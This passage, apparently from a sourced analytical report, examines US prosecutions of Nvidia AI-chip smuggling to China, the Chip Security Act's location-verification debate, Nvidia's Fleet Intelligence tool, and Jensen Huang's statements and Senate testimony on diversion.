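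### The dispute over White House records

In early June 2026 Judge Hoyt went further than the defence had asked and ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished presidential material on the relaxed restrictions. He also ordered them to examine "any and all statements published or unpublished" for a policy that might affect enforcement. He had indicated that failing to produce the material would justify dismissing the case.

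In American criminal cases, the duty to share evidence with the defence generally covers what the prosecution team holds, so the order depended on whether the White House was part of that team. The defence had argued that it was part of the team in this case because Trump controls the Justice Department so closely. Hoyt went further and wrote that a president and the department together form "the arm or branch of the government that prosecutes", whatever the relationship between them. By that reasoning, defendants in other federal cases could ask for White House records too. Hoyt was vague about which documents he wanted.

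The Justice Department asked Hoyt to reconsider in the week before the trial, arguing that the communications were privileged, or legally protected from disclosure. He agreed late on 15 June, the day the trial was due to start. According to Bloomberg Law, he did so in a single paragraph at the end of the order delaying the trial, and decided that prosecutors had already met their obligations without the White House records.

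The reversal may not have settled whether the White House can be part of the prosecution, because a finding that prosecutors had shared enough does not rule that out. Before the reversal became known, Cannon said the president's involvement in prosecution decisions could cause the department trouble even if the order was overturned. She thought the administration had "somewhat brought this upon themselves". There is no clear public report of a new trial date or later ruling on the records.

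### The later cases and the tally of defendants

The department brought larger cases while the Texas trial was pending. On 19 March 2026 it unsealed an indictment of three people connected to Supermicro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw. The indictment does not name the company, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). Prosecutors allege a conspiracy to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology through a company in Southeast Asia. They list the B200, a Blackwell chip, among the controlled products, so Nvidia's statement about older generations would not cover every product in this case. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that one of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October. Liaw denies the charges, according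 to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

On 1 October agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a California technology company, over more than $300 million worth of servers. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that the servers contained Nvidia components. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), an FBI official alleged that Lui had sold to the Chinese government itself. If prosecutors prove that, Lui's case will support Ganjei's warnings better than Ganjei's own case does.

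On 17 November the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department issued a joint statement about their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. In it they defended their record, saying that under Trump prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". They did not list the six, but five known cases account for most of the total. One is the failed attempt to buy 750 servers. Prosecutors charged three people in that case on 25 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026).

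| Case | Announced | People charged | Amount alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | November 2025 | 4 | $3.89 million in transfers from China |
| Texas | December 2025 | 3 | $160 million |
| Supermicro | March 2026 | 3 | $2.5 billion |
| 750 servers | March 2026 | 3 | about $170 million |
| California | October 2026 | 1 | more than $300 million |

That makes 14 people, which leaves three defendants and one investigation, or two defendants if the departments counted Hao Global. The "billions" come almost entirely from the Supermicro case. The other four cases total about $630 million, including chips the defendants never managed to buy.

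The figure of 17 also counts people who were charged, whether or not they have been convicted. Of the 14 in the table, at least two, Hsu and Sun, have pleaded guilty. The departments added that export penalties had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but the eighteen-fold figure covers export cases of every kind, so it does not show how much of the increase came from chips.

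## How lawmakers used the cases, and Nvidia's answers

Some members of Congress cited the smuggling cases as a reason to require location verification, a technical check that a chip is in the country where it is supposed to be. Others used the cases to challenge Jensen Huang's claim that there was no evidence of diversion. Nvidia resisted on both points in 2025 but had softened its position on both by December 2026.

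### The Chip Security Act

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, argued for location verification as soon as the Florida indictment became public. He called the episode the "latest example" of Chinese attempts to flout export controls and said it showed the need for a law, as Hurtado and colleagues reported. Lawmakers had already introduced a bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025, the month agents took the New Jersey goods in the Texas case.

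The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic with no legal training, quotes the main provisions. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has gone somewhere it should not, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques already feasible when the bill passes. Commerce would choose among several kinds of mechanism. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), these include inspections of the buyer's premises, attestations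 by companies and signals from the chips themselves.

That choice matters a great deal because an attestation is a signed assurance, and Hsu gave Lenovo false assurances about both of his first two orders. Inspectors are harder to fool, but Rehman points out that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections and does not require them to be unannounced.

Signals from the chip are the most demanding option. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives a reply within ten milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence because network congestion could also cause it, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply at all.

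### Would verification have caught the Texas shipments?

The Act could not have stopped the known shipments, because lawmakers introduced it only as the last of them were leaving or sitting in a warehouse. It is a separate question whether a working location check would have stopped them if the chips had carried one from the start.

The 480 H100s in Hsu's first order flew to Hong Kong in November 2024. A signal could have revealed this only after somebody had installed the boards in servers, switched them on and connected them to a network, which would have been too late to stop the shipment. But a warning before 17 January 2025, when Hsu paid the deposit on a second, much larger order, might have led Lenovo to refuse him.

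Even this best case depends on two further conditions. Hsu had told Lenovo that the first end user was in the United States, and the bill covers chips that go abroad. A seller who believed he was making a domestic sale would have had no duty to include the check, unless Nvidia built it into every chip. Somebody would also have had to treat a lack of response from the servers as a warning and follow it up, since the new owners could have kept them offline.

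The bill would have applied more directly to the second order, for which Hsu named an AI company in Thailand. An inspector would presumably have discovered that the company had no chips, but only after the delivery date, and BIS had detained the first boards in Atlanta well before then. The New Jersey goods were still boxed in the United States when agents found them, so a location check would have shown nothing wrong. *2 Chinese Nationals Detained Over Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips* (Fang, 2025) reports that prosecutors date the scheme to at least November 2023. If chips were reaching China that early, there was over a year before the Atlanta seizure in which a check could have exposed the network.

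Moolenaar's own example supports his argument somewhat better. The 400 A100s in the Florida case allegedly reached China in two shipments over about three months, through countries where the chips could first have reported a legitimate location. An alert about the first shipment might have stopped the second. But the A100 was already several years old, and a new check would have had to work on hardware that wasn't designed for it. In both cases, verification looks more useful for catching a repeat buyer than for stopping a shipment.

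### Nvidia's objection and its own tool

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in a company blog post against building backdoors and kill switches into chips. *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusation of Hidden Controls* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) summarises his argument that such features create a single point of failure that hackers could exploit and would erode trust in American technology. His example was the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. He argued that good security depends on transparency and user control rather than hidden triggers in firmware.

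Nvidia had a commercial reason to emphasize its promise that its chips contained no "tracking and positioning" functions. Chinese officials had just questioned its executives about whether the H20, then approved for export, had them. The promise was meant for Chinese customers as much as for Congress.

The objection is strongest against kill switches, because anyone who stole control of one could shut down a hospital's or a bank's servers. It is weaker against location checks, because a stolen reading could reveal where a data centre is, which is a real but much smaller harm. The provisions Rehman quotes call for verification but not for a way to disable the chip. Software that the owner installs and can inspect would also meet most of Reber's conditions, but a smuggler could choose not to install it.

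Nvidia chose this kind of software. It announced an optional location tool in December 2025, and on 30 November 2026 it made a free tool called Fleet Intelligence compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Nvidia said this would help with "the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion", as quoted in Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool works much like the check described above, using communication delays and server data, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

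That is a small share of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia reported $89 billion in data-centre revenue for one quarter of 2026, enough to buy nearly 900,000 GPUs even at $100,000 each. The new requirement would also not have covered Hao Global, an American company that did not run a cloud.

The tool does make it harder to argue that verification cannot work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account deserves some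 caution, but Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later fits it well.

The Chip Security Act was still not law in early December 2026. Its best chance is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for "a slate of bills" to restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). The slate probably includes the Chip Security Act.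 If it passes with the defence bill this winter, the deadline for Commerce to require the checks will fall around the end of 2027, which Rehman considers far too slow.

### "No evidence" of diversion

The challenge to Nvidia's credibility centres on its chief executive, Huang. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's most senior Democrat, quotes him as saying that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". She cites Bloomberg coverage from 17 May and 20 November 2025. According to the May headline, Huang saw no evidence of diversion into China. According to the November headline, he said there was no diversion, which is a stronger claim, although headlines often compress what people say.

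Huang's statement in May was wrong, but he may have believed it. Agents had emptied the New Jersey warehouse four days earlier but had not announced it, and nothing in the Texas affidavits suggests that he knew.

By November Huang had much less excuse. Nvidia had already responded to the Financial Times's July report on large-scale smuggling. In August prosecutors had charged two Chinese nationals with exporting Nvidia chips through a company in El Monte, California. (That case may also be the investigation missing from the Justice Department's tally of six. Its two defendants, plus Hao Global, would bring the total to exactly 17.) The court unsealed the Florida indictment on the day of Huang's television interview. According to Hurtado and colleagues, he tried to reassure viewers in that interview about Nvidia's standards and inspections.

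Huang's "no evidence" was no longer a fair description, because a grand jury has to hear evidence before it issues an indictment, even though an indictment is only an accusation. He may not have heard about the indictment when he spoke. He could have said that nobody had yet publicly proved diversion in court. The Texas announcement on 8 December removed the remaining doubt by making Hsu's guilty plea public.

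### Warren's speech and letter

Warren took up the Texas case three days later, in a Senate speech on 11 December 2025, and called for Huang and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about the decision to allow H200 sales to China. She noted that the Justice Department had announced its crackdown on the same day as that decision and asked whether Trump would "muzzle his own Justice Department". A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, replied that there was an obvious difference between smuggling chips to unknown buyers and exporting them to named users after a security inspection. Nvidia said that sales would still need a licence and accused the administration's critics of helping foreign competitors (Alper, 2025, *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*).

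Desai made the stronger legal argument in this exchange. Prosecutors brought larger cases in 2026, so Warren's fear has not come true so far. Nvidia's reply addressed licensed sales but not the smuggling.

Warren's letter of 1 June 2026 was narrower and harder to dismiss. She sent it to Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, and Brooke Seawell, who chairs the audit committee of its board. She cited the Florida and Texas cases alongside the Supermicro indictment and argued that they undermined Huang's claims. She asked whether the committee agreed that diversion worth billions of dollars was a material risk to Nvidia, and whether, since the Supermicro indictment, it had reviewed the company's customer checks and its monitoring of products after sale. She also asked whether anyone independent had evaluated the compliance programme, and what records the committee had received to support executives'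 claims of "no evidence".

The last question is the most useful because it concerns records that either exist or don't. If Nvidia had investigated and found nothing, it should have a file on the investigation. If Huang spoke without one, "no evidence" meant only that he had not seen any.

Some of the letter's other material is weaker. It cites Culper Research for the claim that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year, partly through diversion. Culper is an investment firm that had bet against Nvidia's shares, so it stood to profit if investors believed the claim.

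Warren set a deadline of 18 June. It is unclear whether Teter or Seawell replied. The board acted on the issue five months later, when Nvidia announced a standing committee to oversee national security and export compliance. The committee addresses her concern about future oversight, but not her question about the records behind Huang's claims.

### Megaspeed

By the time of that announcement, on 17 November 2026, attention had moved from the Florida and Texas cases to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had reportedly acquired billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The Justice and Commerce Departments gave the official chronology the same day. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's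 premises with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the investigation.

None of this is a finding that Megaspeed diverted chips. The departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The "no sell" list shows that Nvidia had become suspicious enough to stop selling, and Huang acknowledges no more than that. In prepared remarks for House members on 1 December 2026, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, according to ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026).

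Huang told senators two days later how the suspicion arose. During a site visit, Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers that were still in their boxes, and Teter then stopped shipments, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports. This is the clearest known example of Nvidia checking on a customer after a sale, and so of the "strict scrutiny" its spokespeople described. It also makes Huang's position in November 2025 look worse, because five months earlier his company had cut off a major customer that was under federal investigation and had refused an inspection, which is arguably some evidence of diversion, though not proof.

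Accounts differ on when Huang learned of the suspicion. The Straits Times says he first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says he first learned of the government's investigation in 2024, though it may mean only that the investigation began then. If he knew in 2024, Nvidia could have kept selling to Megaspeed for six months or more while he knew of the suspicion.

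That period matters legally because, under BIS guidance that Warren quotes in her letter, a seller who goes ahead despite unexplained "red flags" risks having had "knowledge" of a violation. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate, Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it thought were diverting them to China or were going to. That could be true even if Nvidia ignored warnings that should have changed its mind.

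### The experts' letter, the subpoenas and Huang's testimony

In a letter on 17 November 2026, fifteen national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling after receiving evidence of diversion, or had "deliberately blinded itself to export control violations". The signatories included David Buckley, a former inspector general of the CIA, and Chris McGuire, who worked on chips in the Biden administration. According to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026), they described several of the past year's prosecutions as a pattern. They did not claim to know what an investigation would find. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, organised the letter.

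The Justice Department subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness around this time. Sources told ABC News that the company was not the subject of the investigation, which concerned Megaspeed and others. Prosecutors often subpoena companies that hold useful sales records, so the subpoenas are weak evidence about Nvidia's own conduct. A spokesperson said Nvidia cooperates with all government requests for information.

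Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, nearly a year after Warren first called for his testimony. He told the senators that he "regretfully" believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR describes this as his first public acknowledgement of smuggling he had long denied. He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

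Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain that runs through computer companies, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). That explanation fits the Texas case much better than the statement about the secondary market, since Hsu bought from a computer company. It also shifts some responsibility to companies like Lenovo. In his written testimony, Huang said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". A year earlier, Nvidia's spokespeople had described the export system as rigorous and comprehensive.

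Warren was not satisfied with the admission. She pressed Huang on whether one of his earlier statements had been true, and he answered, "I made statements that were truthful." The journalist Aaron Rupar (2026) posted the exchange. After the hearing, she said Huang had "demonstrably lied to Congress" and that she would ask fellow committee members about referring him to the Justice Department for perjury, according to Inquisitr's *Warren to begin seeking criminal referral of Jensen Huang for alleged perjury* (2026).

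That is Warren's allegation, and a referral would only ask prosecutors to investigate it. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. Huang's November 2025 television interview was not under oath, so a perjury case would have to be based on what he told Congress in December 2026, including his claim that his earlier statements were truthful. Prosecutors would need to show what he knew about diversion when he made those earlier statements, and the records Warren requested in June are relevant to that.
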